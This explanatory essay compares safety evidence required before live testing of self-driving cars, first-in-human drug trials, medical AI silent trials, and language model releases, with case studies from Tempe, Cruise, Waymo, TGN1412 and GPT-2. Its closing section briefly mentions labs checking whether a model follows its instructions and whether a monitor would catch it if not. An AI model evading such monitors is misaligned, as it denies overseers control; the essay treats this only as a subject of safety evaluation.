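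In California, a company with a driverless testing permit must drive another 25,000 miles with a safety driver (250,000 for heavy trucks) before it makes any of seven changes. These include testing in a new area or on a new type of road, changing the hours of operation, and raising the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. A software update is not one of the seven. The California DMV records the software version when a company applies, but the department's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes that record as only "a marker in time" because versions change so often.

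An earlier draft would have required companies to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. The DMV dropped this requirement after companies complained that nobody could tell which changes were material. The complaint was reasonable, but as a result a company can replace the software that predicts pedestrians a week after receiving its permit, and the miles driven with the old version still count. A fixed set of closed-course and simulated tests for every new version would probably work better than more paperwork or another 25,000 miles.

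### What 50,000 miles can prove

Suppose a car drives the full 50,000 miles without a crash. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate is 3/50,000, or one per 16,667 miles. Human drivers have one reported crash per 526,000 miles in Kalra and Paddock's figures, so this run can't rule out that the car crashes about 30 times as often as people do. The same bound applies to deaths, where it is about 5,500 times the human rate.

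The minimum for trucks is stricter, but 500,000 miles without an event are still consistent with a rate of one event per 167,000 miles, about three times the human crash rate.

The regulation requires a company to report its collisions and failures, but the company can still apply if it has had some. The bound is also weaker for any particular driving condition. If it rains during 2% of the test miles, the company has driven 1,000 miles in the rain, and having no events in those miles only rules out rates above one event per 333 miles.

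The minimum is still useful. If a car's driver has to take over once every 1,000 miles, 50,000 miles will produce about 50 such failures, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 30%. Engineers can see whether the failures cluster at certain junctions and whether the latest fix helped. Completing the miles also shows that the company can maintain its cars, schedule its drivers and collect its data. The burden is small, since ten cars averaging 25 miles an hour for eight hours a day can cover the distance in 25 days.

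Which events a company counts matters as much as how far its cars drive. California used to require companies to report every disengagement, meaning every time a car left autonomous mode. The DMV concluded that these reports gave little insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. A company that told its drivers to be careful looked worse than one that didn't. The new reports cover only takeovers in response to a failure that keeps the system from driving reliably.

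This is a better measure of the car, but it reveals little about the driver. The reports count the failures that drivers catch. A failure that a driver misses may never appear in them if it causes no harm, for example because the other lane was empty. The share of failures that a driver misses is half of the formula for the risk of a supervised test, and to find it the company would have to search the recordings for misses itself.

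### What the industry standards add

SAE J3018, an industry standard, gives voluntary guidance for testing prototype automated vehicles on public roads with a test driver aboard. It treats the driver as part of the safety system. Companies that follow it select and train drivers to supervise the vehicle, keep their workload manageable, and plan how testing will progress from easier to harder conditions. California's training rules cover some of the same ground but include less about how to keep trained drivers attentive several hours into a shift.

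UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the standards organization UL, covers the safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists what the safety case must address, including hazards that developers tend to forget, and requires developers to keep checking whether its assumptions hold once the vehicles are in service. It doesn't set a minimum mileage or a maximum crash rate. Because it isn't mainly about supervised testing, a company still needs a separate safety case for its test program, as Koopman and Osyk propose.

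California requires neither standard. The DMV says no single standard covers the safety of automated driving, so it has companies explain which methods they used. The DMV kept its definition of a safety case even though some commenters objected, according to Inside Global Tech, that it goes further than the one in UL 4600.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigation is the most detailed public account of how a supervised road test can fail.

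| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
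| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; system recognizes an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily toward the car's lane. It treated her as either standing still or moving with the traffic, as a vehicle or bicycle would. It never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

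Uber had limited the system to braking at 7 meters per second squared, with the braking force building up gradually. Within those limits, a car going 45 miles an hour needs about 140 feet to stop. The car was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact and around 170 feet away at 2.6 seconds, so a correct prediction at either moment would have left it enough room to stop.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits. Uber had also programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, accepting a greater risk of missed obstacles to reduce needless stops from false alarms. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the system didn't alert her that it had begun.

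When the second was over, the software still calculated that it couldn't avoid a collision, so it didn't brake hard. Uber had not designed it to brake just to make a crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. If it had braked at its permitted maximum from the moment it detected the emergency, and the brakes had reached full force at once, its speed at impact would have been below 20.

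The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking. Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Uber did not replace everything the factory system did. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its factory system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

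That left the driver, who had placed her phone at the bottom of the center console and was streaming a television show. Over 31.5 minutes of driving, she looked down toward it 34% of the time. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the impact.

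Nobody would have predicted this from her file. She had completed a three-week training program and later refresher classes, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and received a performance award. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was switching off, and she took control three seconds later. She would presumably have passed a closed-course test in which an alarm announces each fault. But the Tempe failure was silent, and such a test wouldn't have shown whether she kept watching the road when no alarm sounded.

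Under the formula for supervised tests, if a car has a dangerous failure every 1,000 miles and its driver misses a third of them, it will crash every 3,000 miles. The real share of misses would be lower than the share of time the driver spends looking down, since many glances are short, but it would still be far above the 1% or 0.1% that makes such a test defensible.

Uber could have known that its driver was using her phone, because a camera recorded her throughout, but the NTSB found that the company rarely checked the recordings. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, so there was no colleague who might have told her to put the phone away. After the crash, the company brought back the second operator and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. It also changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

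The crash also shows the limits of mileage as evidence of safety. Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if they completed it each time. That is more than ten times California's minimum for a car. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. This record looked fairly good, and nothing in it suggested that the software would fail to identify a woman pushing a bicycle. On the fatal trip, the system reported no sensor or system failures.

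California's 2026 rules might have prevented the crash. They would have required Uber to apply for a permit and justify its choices in writing, which Arizona did not. A reviewer who read that the car waits a second before emergency braking, with the factory automatic braking switched off and only one person at the wheel, ought to have objected. The requirement for controlled tests might also have helped. Uber allowed its cars on city roads at night at up to 45 miles an hour, so a fair simulation of those conditions would include someone crossing in the dark. A few runs with a dummy and a bicycle would probably have exposed the problem. But the rules let the company choose the scenarios, and they don't require anyone to check that the driver is watching the road.

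### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Unlike the car in Tempe, which failed to stop, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped on October 2, 2023, but then made things worse by moving again.

A human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise self-driving car. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her, and she ended up underneath it. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles an hour. According to the recall notice Cruise filed in November 2023, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. It was programmed to clear the lane after a side impact, but it should have stayed put after a frontal one.

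Pulling over is normally sensible after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may get hit from behind or block an ambulance. Cruise had particular reason to program its cars to get out of the way, because federal regulators had opened an inquiry in December 2022 into its cars stopping in the street. The California DMV cites that inquiry as background to its new requirement that companies report every driverless car that gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs someone to retrieve or drive it.

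The Cruise car could not recognize when pulling over was dangerous. To do that, it needed to identify what it had hit and where that person was. If a car can't determine this, the safer default is to stay stopped until a human has checked the cameras, because moving can kill someone, while staying stopped delays other drivers.

Cruise's cars had driven several million miles without anyone at the wheel, many times the state's minimum. Those miles were unlikely to reveal how the cars would respond to a person trapped underneath, because that happens extremely rarely. Engineers can recreate the situation on a closed course in an afternoon. They push a dummy under the front of the car, trigger the collision sensors in different ways, and see whether the wheels turn. Because the first failure can cause terrible injuries and the test takes little time, a car should have to pass it before driving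 without a human aboard.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash. Under the 2026 rules, a safety case must address the risk of "exacerbating injury", which is what the car did, and include a section on how the company responds after a crash. But the rules' definition of a minimal risk condition mentions only the risk of a crash, not the risk to someone the car has already hit. For deployment, the rules also require an explanation of how a failing car will move a safe distance from the traffic lanes, "to the extent practicable". A company that followed this requirement without considering trapped pedestrians could build a car that repeats the same maneuver.

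### Waymo and school buses, 2025 to 2026

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing in front of it. In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around such a bus while children were getting off. Waymo said that the bus had been blocking a driveway and that neither the lights nor the stop sign was visible from the car's position. Federal regulators opened an investigation in October.

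The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. In one case a child was still in the road. Waymo updated its software in November and recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December, but the district reported further violations after the update. In January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation. None of these incidents had injured anyone by then.

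California's rules already require a driverless test car to be designed to follow all the traffic laws that apply in its domain, including those on stopping for school buses. But this requirement is broad and doesn't specify which laws the car must be shown to follow. The rules require a separate certification covering emergency vehicles but not one covering school buses, although a mistake near a bus could kill a child.

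Waymo could arguably fix its cars' illegal passing of school buses while keeping the cars on the road. They crash much less often than human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally, so holding back the whole service over one defect might have led to more injuries than it prevented. Buses' lights, signs and stop arms also differ from one district to another, so some of the learning has to happen locally.

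A low average crash rate doesn't show that a self-driving car will stop for school buses, because the cars meet so few stopped buses per mile. Most of the learning can happen before the driver is removed. Waymo's cars could have met thousands of buses with a safety driver at the wheel to make sure the cars stopped, and a silent trial could have recorded more. On a closed course, engineers could use a rented bus and a child-sized foam dummy to test every angle of approach, including from a driveway where the bus blocks the view of its stop sign. Stopping for school buses can therefore be field-tuned while there is a driver, and should be a prerequisite for removing the driver.

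A company that hasn't yet met the standard can also limit where and when its cars drive. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when children get on and off school buses, and Waymo declined. The pause would have reduced service for a few hours a day, while the children had no way to avoid the cars.

The minimum reliability has to be high because a large fleet meets many school buses. Suppose its cars encounter 200 stopped buses each school day. At 99% reliability, which takes 299 clean stops to demonstrate, they would illegally pass two buses a day. At 99.9% they would pass one a week, and at 99.99% about one every ten weeks. Demonstrating 99.99% reliability takes around 30,000 clean stops in a row, which is too many for a closed course but feasible with a good simulator and recordings of real buses.

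## What must be known before a drug or a medical AI is first tried on patients?

A safety driver can take over when a test car makes a mistake, but a drug can't be removed once a volunteer has swallowed it. Drug developers therefore verify more than carmakers do before the first live test, and they start with a dose that should have almost no effect. Developers of medical AI can run a silent trial first, which isn't possible with a drug.

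### What has to come before the first dose

The ICH, an international council of drug regulators and manufacturers, recommends which studies should come before which trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the American text of this guideline as *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials* (2010). Under the guideline, the early studies can be limited but must be good enough to reveal the harms that might occur in the planned trial.

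Researchers give the drug to two mammalian species, one of them not a rodent, usually for at least as long as the human trial will last. For trials longer than six months, the guideline recommends six months of dosing in rodents and nine in the other species. The highest dose is often the most the animals can tolerate, or one that gives them 50 times the exposure planned for people. The researchers want to know which organs the drug damages, at what dose, and whether the damage heals. They also look for the highest dose that does no observable harm, the "no observed adverse effect level", which helps them set the first human dose.

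The length of the animal study matters because some damage builds up slowly. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that animals had tolerated at a hundred times the human dose. In a pilot study, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks, and researchers at first found no liver damage. In the 13th week of the next trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail. The doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived only with liver transplants. When researchers later gave the drug to infected woodchucks, the animals began to sicken in about the 12th week. Before the trial, nobody had run a study of that kind for that long.

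Some drugs kill without causing organ damage a pathologist would notice, for example by disturbing the heart's rhythm. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic S 7 A Safety Pharmacology Studies for Human Pharmaceuticals* (2001) therefore asks for a "core battery" of tests on the heart and circulation, breathing, and the nervous system. Researchers measure blood pressure, heart rate and the heart's electrical signal in animals, along with movement, coordination, reflexes and body temperature. They also have to measure breathing with instruments, because watching the animals is generally not enough.

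These functions come first because a person can die within minutes if one fails. The kidneys and gut can falter for a while without irreversible harm, so their tests can usually wait. The order changes if the trial enrolls people who are already vulnerable. For example, a drug for Crohn's disease, which inflames the gut, may need gut tests early. Developers may skip the battery for cell-killing drugs meant for end-stage cancer patients, who have less to lose from an unknown side effect and little time to wait.

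Before anyone receives even a single dose, the FDA text also calls for a test of whether the drug causes gene mutations, usually in bacteria. It calls for a test for broken chromosomes before repeated doses, and the full set of tests before phase 2. These tests are quick, and a trial would be a very poor way to learn the same thing, because a cancer caused by damaged DNA might appear years after the trial ended.

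### What can wait

| Property | When developers normally need the evidence | Main reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| General toxicity in two species | Before the first dose, then longer studies before longer trials | Sets the dose and shows what to monitor |
| Heart, breathing and nervous system | Before the first dose | Failure can kill within minutes |
| Gene mutations | Before the first dose | Quick to test, and the harm is delayed and permanent |
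| Male and female fertility | Before large or long trials | Earlier animal studies already examine the reproductive organs |
| Harm to an embryo | Before phase 3 in the US; often earlier in Europe and Japan | Early trials can prevent pregnancy |
| Cancer from long use | Before marketing, occasionally after approval | Early volunteers take the drug only briefly |
| Whether the drug works | During phases 2 and 3 | Only patients can show it |

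Animal cancer studies come last, despite how serious cancer is, because they typically take about two years and most drugs fail for other reasons long before then. A volunteer who takes ten tablets also runs a much smaller risk than a patient who takes one every day for decades, and the genetic tests catch many of the worst candidates. If there is significant cause for concern about cancer, the developer has to provide the study results before the relevant trials begin.

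A developer can limit the chance that a drug reaches an embryo instead of first fully measuring the harm it could do. Up to 150 women who could become pregnant may take a drug for up to three months after only preliminary animal studies, if they use precautions against pregnancy. The guideline allows this on the grounds that very few pregnancies occur in trials of this size and length. A woman who doesn't use highly effective birth control can join only after the full set of reproductive and genetic studies is complete.

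A developer can also do fewer animal studies if volunteers receive less of the drug. In a microdose trial, each volunteer receives a total of at most 100 micrograms or a hundredth of the dose that has an effect, whichever is lower. Researchers might use such a trial to see on a scan where the drug goes. One single-dose toxicity study, usually in rodents, can support the trial without the core battery or the genetic tests.

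### What the three phases measure

In the United States, the developer submits its evidence to the FDA, which has 30 days to object before the trial begins. Phase 1 usually involves a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Researchers measure how long the drug stays in the body, what side effects it causes, and how these change as the dose rises. In phase 2, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to look for signs that it works and to choose a dose. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, which also reveals some less common side effects.

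By the 3/n rule, if 30 people take a drug in a phase 1 trial and none has a particular side effect, the trial rules out only rates above about one in ten. Ruling out rates above one in a thousand would take 3,000 patients with no cases. Phase 1 trials are therefore too small to reliably find rare reactions, and their safety depends on avoiding common ones, mostly by getting the dose right.

### The first dose of TGN1412

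On March 13, 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases. The antibody binds to CD28, a protein on the surface of immune cells called T cells, and can activate them without the second signal they normally need.

The company had given monkeys 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight once a week for four weeks without seeing any harm. The FDA had a standard method for converting such a figure into a human dose. Small animals generally clear a drug faster for their weight than people do, so the method compares body surface instead of weight alone. A monkey has about 12 kilograms of body weight per square meter of skin, and an adult human has about 37:

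50 mg/kg × 12/37 ≈ 16 mg/kg

Dividing the human equivalent dose by a safety factor of ten gives a maximum starting dose of 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero chose a much lower dose, 0.1 mg/kg, which was 1/160 of the human equivalent dose and 1/500 of the dose the monkeys had tolerated.

This looks very cautious, but it only answers the question of how much of the drug harmed monkeys. Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a presentation for a British industry task force, instead calculates how much of the drug would have an effect in people. The share of CD28 proteins that the antibody occupies is roughly

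occupancy = free drug ÷ (free drug + K)

where K is the concentration at which half of them are occupied, 1.88 nanomolar for TGN1412. A man who weighs 70 kilograms received 7 milligrams. Spread through 2.5 liters of blood plasma, that makes 18.7 nanomolar, of which about 17.8 stays free. The occupancy is then 17.8 ÷ 19.7, or 90%.

A dose that was supposed to be tiny had therefore occupied nearly all of its targets. For a drug that blocks a protein, occupying 90% of the targets may be a reasonable start, because the most the drug can do is block the protein completely. For a drug that activates immune cells, Sims suggests staying below about 10%, which here means a dose of roughly 0.001 mg/kg. A laboratory test points to a similar dose. TGN1412's mouse-derived parent antibody made human T cells multiply at 0.1 micrograms per milliliter, a concentration that about 0.003 mg/kg would produce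 in a person. The men in London received 30 to 100 times these doses.

The 90% figure is calculated and may be too high. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* reports laboratory measurements of about 45% to 80% under the same conditions. Even 45% occupancy is far too much for a first dose of a drug like this one.

### What happened to the men

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) is an unusually detailed account by the doctors who treated the volunteers. All six men who received the drug had an inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes. It began with headaches, muscle pain and shivering, and their blood pressure fell a few hours later. Their immune systems were releasing huge amounts of cytokines, the signaling proteins that drive inflammation. Eight hours after the infusion, the typical count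 of lymphocytes, the white blood cells that include T cells, had dropped by 97%.

Between 12 and 16 hours after the infusion, the six men went into intensive care with failing lungs and kidneys, and all needed dialysis. They stayed there for 4 to 21 days. All survived, though some had permanent injuries.

### Why the monkeys stayed well

The company had tested the drug on monkeys because their CD28 closely resembles the human version. In a commentary on the trial, St. Clair (2008) suggested that the match wasn't close enough, citing four differences in the outer part of the protein. But *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the outer part was identical to the human one in the 25 monkeys whose gene was sequenced. TGN1412 also bound to monkey and human cells about equally well.

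A better explanation is that monkeys don't have CD28 on all the same cells as humans. Humans have it on their effector memory T cells, which remain after earlier infections and release cytokines quickly. In the species TeGenero used, these cells lack CD28, so the antibody could not bind to them. This explanation may be incomplete. According to *Living in LALA land*, researchers also seem to have underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which attaches to different receptors.

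Tests on human blood cells could have revealed the danger of TGN1412, but only in the right setup. Attarwala notes that the antibody had passed conventional tests on human white blood cells. After the disaster, a team tried six ways of presenting it to blood cells. St. Clair reports that human cells released large amounts of cytokines when the antibody had dried onto the plastic, or when cells from blood vessel walls were present. Monkey cells did not. A developer could have run these tests for very little money, but would have had to suspect that the usual test was missing something.

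There were reasons to suspect that the drug might cause a cytokine reaction. Cytokine levels had risen moderately in the monkeys given the high dose, and TeGenero's own documents mentioned the possibility. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* cites the precedent of muromonab-CD3, an older antibody against T cells that was known to cause such reactions, particularly at the first dose.

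### Ten minutes apart

Eight men took part in the trial, and two received a saltwater placebo. The staff started the infusions at 8 a.m., ten minutes apart, so the eighth began about 70 minutes after the first. Headaches started 50 to 90 minutes after the infusion, so most of the other men had already received the drug by the time the first could feel ill. Attarwala writes that the last volunteer received it even though the first already had symptoms.

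Waiting two hours after giving the first man the drug would probably have spared the other five. St. Clair also concludes that longer observation would have spared them. Waiting a day between volunteers would have added only about a week to a development program that takes years.

The British regulator, the MHRA, had approved the schedule. *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* quotes its spokesperson as saying that dosing everyone within two hours had "appeared to be reasonable" because of the large safety margin. This is a weak defense, because the margin was based on monkey data, and spacing out the doses is meant to protect volunteers in case those data are wrong. If the margin is a reason to drop the spacing, one error in the monkey data defeats both safeguards.

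The site was also slow to respond. The men first received steroids about five and a half hours after the infusion, and their eight-hour blood samples went to an outside laboratory, so the results weren't available as their condition worsened. But the trial unit rented space in a hospital with an intensive care ward, and without that ward some of the men would probably have died. Before a drug is first given to people, the trial site must be able to recognize and treat the most likely bad reaction, and this is as much a prerequisite as the animal studies.

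### What Europe changed

A British expert group recommended giving the first dose of a higher-risk drug to one person, then waiting long enough for a reaction to develop before giving it to anyone else. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* also reports that the group thought immune drugs may be better tried first in patients with the disease than in healthy people.

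The European Union adopted its own guideline in 2007 and tightened it in the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017). Developers now have to estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, using human cells where possible. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose at which the drug would become active. The less certain developers are about the target and the animal data, the more they should base the starting dose on this estimate rather than on the no-harm dose in animals.

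Developers also have to justify their choice of animal, and the guideline warns that a close match between the human and animal targets doesn't guarantee similar effects. They should give intravenous drugs by slow infusion where appropriate, so that staff can stop partway. TGN1412 was infused over 3 to 6 minutes, too quickly for stopping to be a realistic option. In each dose group, one volunteer should receive the active drug before the rest of the group. If the trial has a placebo, a second volunteer can receive it at the same time. The London trial had no such rule, so the first of its eight volunteers had a one-in-four chance of receiving salt water, in which case his good health would not have been evidence that the drug was safe.

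A lower starting dose might well have prevented the disaster. A Russian company later gave the same antibody, renamed TAB08, to new volunteers, starting at a thousandth of the London dose, and none of them had a cytokine storm. But Sims points out that a safe starting dose only postpones the problem, because the dose has to rise until the drug does something. Some drugs' effects increase gradually with the dose, while others go from no effect to a dangerous one with little warning. TeGenero had planned to go from 0.1 to 0.5 mg/kg in a single step.

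The 2017 guideline therefore requires limits on each dose increase, a maximum exposure, and rules for stopping, all set in advance. Doses can change within those limits as results come in. In the terms used for street robots, the dose is a field-tuned property, while the rules for changing it are a prerequisite.

### BIA 10-2474

The revision followed a second disaster, in a trial of BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, France. This experimental drug blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports that volunteers took single doses of up to 100 milligrams without serious problems. In January 2016, another group started taking 50 milligrams a day, and six participants had serious reactions, but only after five or six doses. *Beyond Body Weight* reports that one died and others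 had severe brain damage.

Hundreds of people had taken other drugs of this type without similar harm. According to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, American and European regulators investigated for almost 18 months and concluded that this compound had acted on something other than its intended target. The good safety record of similar drugs therefore did not remove the need to check what else this one did.

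The animal studies had given some warning. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* describes animal deaths at high doses, and unsteadiness and weakness even at doses below the toxic level. It is easy to read too much into these findings in hindsight, since animals often die in studies designed to find the highest tolerable dose. The staff's failure to stop in time is harder to excuse, because the first volunteer went to the hospital on a Sunday evening and the others in the group received their next dose on Monday morning. A stopping rule works only if someone is required to check on the last patient before giving the next dose.

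### Fewer animal tests

In December 2022, the US Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests and allowed developers to use evidence from human cells, miniature organs on chips and computer models instead. In April 2025, the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibodies. That December it proposed dropping monkey studies longer than three months for many antibodies that bind to a single target.

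In 2026 the United States is therefore partway through the change. The long monkey studies mostly support longer trials and marketing, so dropping them barely changes what a developer must know before the first human dose. For ordinary chemical drugs, the ICH guideline still recommends toxicity studies in two species.

TGN1412 supports the new methods, since tests on human cells revealed a danger that tests on monkeys could not. But it also shows that a test on human cells can miss the same danger if it is set up wrongly. And a test on blood cells can't show what three months of fialuridine would do to a liver. The sensible course is probably to replace animal tests one at a time, each after a new method has been shown to catch the failures the old one caught and preferably some it missed.

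### How a silent trial works in a hospital

Medical AI has no equivalent of the first dose in a monkey, but a hospital can run it in a silent trial, with its predictions hidden from the doctors. Take a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection:

1. The developers fix the version of the software and decide in advance how accurate it has to be, and at what score it would raise an alarm.
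2. Engineers connect it to the hospital's live records and send its predictions to a hidden log.
3. The program scores each patient at the moment when a doctor would need the warning, using only the information available at that time.
4. Clinicians who haven't seen the scores later determine which patients really had sepsis.
5. The team compares the two, both overall and for separate groups of patients, wards and machines.
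6. If the software falls short, the team fixes it and repeats the trial with new patients.

The third step, a silent trial, catches problems that don't show up in old records. In a finished record, a blood result appears next to the time when a nurse drew the sample, even if the laboratory took four hours to report it. A program trained on such records may depend on information that isn't available yet when it has to decide. The silent trial also exposes broken data feeds, changed units and missing fields.

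It also shows how many false alarms to expect. Suppose the program detects 80% of sepsis cases and correctly clears 90% of other patients. In a test set where half the patients have sepsis, 89% of its alarms are right. On a ward where only 2% have it, there are 20 cases among 1,000 patients. The program catches 16 of them and raises 98 false alarms. Only 14% of its alarms are right, so the nurses would soon start ignoring them.

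Errors that affect small groups of patients take much longer to find. If a minority makes up 5% of patients and 2% of them develop sepsis, the hospital has to include 50,000 patients to see 50 cases in that group. A silent trial of a few thousand patients can't show that the program works equally well for everyone, even if its overall accuracy is excellent.

### A silent trial in Toronto

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a good example from a children's hospital in Toronto. The researchers' software examined ultrasound images of babies with swollen kidneys and predicted which kidneys were blocked. They measured its accuracy as the chance that it would score a randomly chosen blocked kidney higher than a randomly chosen unblocked one. On this measure, a perfect program gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

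The software had scored 0.90 during development, but in the silent trial it scored 0.50, no better than chance. The team found that the babies' ages, the distribution of blockages between left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the software scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further groups of patients.

No child received worse care because of the failure. If the hospital had gone straight to live use based on the 0.90 result, doctors would have had worthless advice when choosing between surgery and waiting. This is a strong case for requiring a silent trial before medical AI is used live, wherever the software can run in one.

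Hospitals don't yet have a common standard for silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) examined 75 of them and found wide differences in what researchers called them, why they ran them and what they reported. Most papers gave technical measures of accuracy. Far fewer described how the team had checked the predictions against what happened to patients, which is the reason for waiting for live data. The papers also contained less about the people who would use the software.

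### What hidden predictions can't show

A silent trial can't show how doctors will react to the predictions, because nobody sees them. Doctors might ignore a correct warning, order needless tests after a false one, or stop checking for the illness themselves. Comparing the predictions with what happened to patients can also mislead. If a doctor notices an infection early and treats it, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the program's correct warning will count as a false alarm.

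Researchers can study some of these reactions without putting patients at risk. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

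This was in effect a closed-course test of the supervisor. A hospital that argues its software is safe because a doctor checks every result should have to run a test like this first, since a doctor who accepts most of the software's errors provides little protection. The result may not carry over exactly to the clinic, where doctors know a real patient is waiting but are also busier.

Some reactions to a medical AI appear only in live use. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, observed Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease in clinics in Thailand. The software rejected 21% of the images as too poor to assess, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that weren't dark enough. A silent trial, in which the software's results aren't used in care, could have found that problem. But it would have been less likely to reveal that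 some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a referral could mean a long trip to a hospital.

### The first live use

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting this first small live trial, when clinicians see the software's advice and can act on it. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published it in 2022, with 17 items specific to AI and 10 that apply to most clinical studies. This stage comes between the silent trial and a large randomized trial, much like phase 1 and early phase 2 trials for drugs.

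Researchers who follow it describe who used the software, how they learned to use it, and which patients they used it on. They report how often clinicians agreed with the software's advice and why they departed from it, whether the software was easy to use, and whether users got better with practice. They also list significant errors and malfunctions, including those that users caused, and any harm or risk to patients.

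Teams may change the software during such a trial, but under the guideline they should report each change, when and why they made it, and how the results differed afterwards. Readers can then tell which version produced which results. California asks less of self-driving car companies when they update their software.

DECIDE-AI doesn't set a minimum accuracy or specify when a hospital may start testing, so a team could run a reckless trial and still follow the guideline fully when reporting it. Before the trial, the hospital still has to decide how many missed cases it will tolerate, who can switch the software off, and how doctors will work without it.

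## What do AI laboratories check before a language model leaves the sandbox?

Before a language model gets access to real systems, AI laboratories now check what dangerous tasks it can do, whether it follows its instructions, whether a monitor would notice if it didn't, and whether filters stop people from misusing it. When these checks happen matters as much as what they cover, because a model usually first acts in a live environment when the developer's own staff start using it, before any customer does.

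### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening sentence in plausible English. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published only a small version with 124 million parameters and held back the training data, the training code and the larger versions. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full model in November.

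Between releases, OpenAI and several outside research groups studied how convincing the model's text was and how easily software could detect it. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for text from the version released in May. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text. The company also searched for signs of misuse and reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of it.

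The schedule resembles the rising doses of a drug trial, except that OpenAI could not withdraw a version after releasing it. The company had published the model's weights (the file containing its parameters), and anyone who had downloaded them could keep, copy and retrain the model. If serious misuse had appeared in September, OpenAI could have withheld the November version but not switched off the August one. It also couldn't see what people did with their copies, so its records would not have shown what a careful spammer was doing.

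Withholding the model didn't delay others for long either. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published their own re-creation of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of rented computing.

In 2020, OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. The company could read requests, adjust filters and close accounts, which made a staged release mostly reversible.

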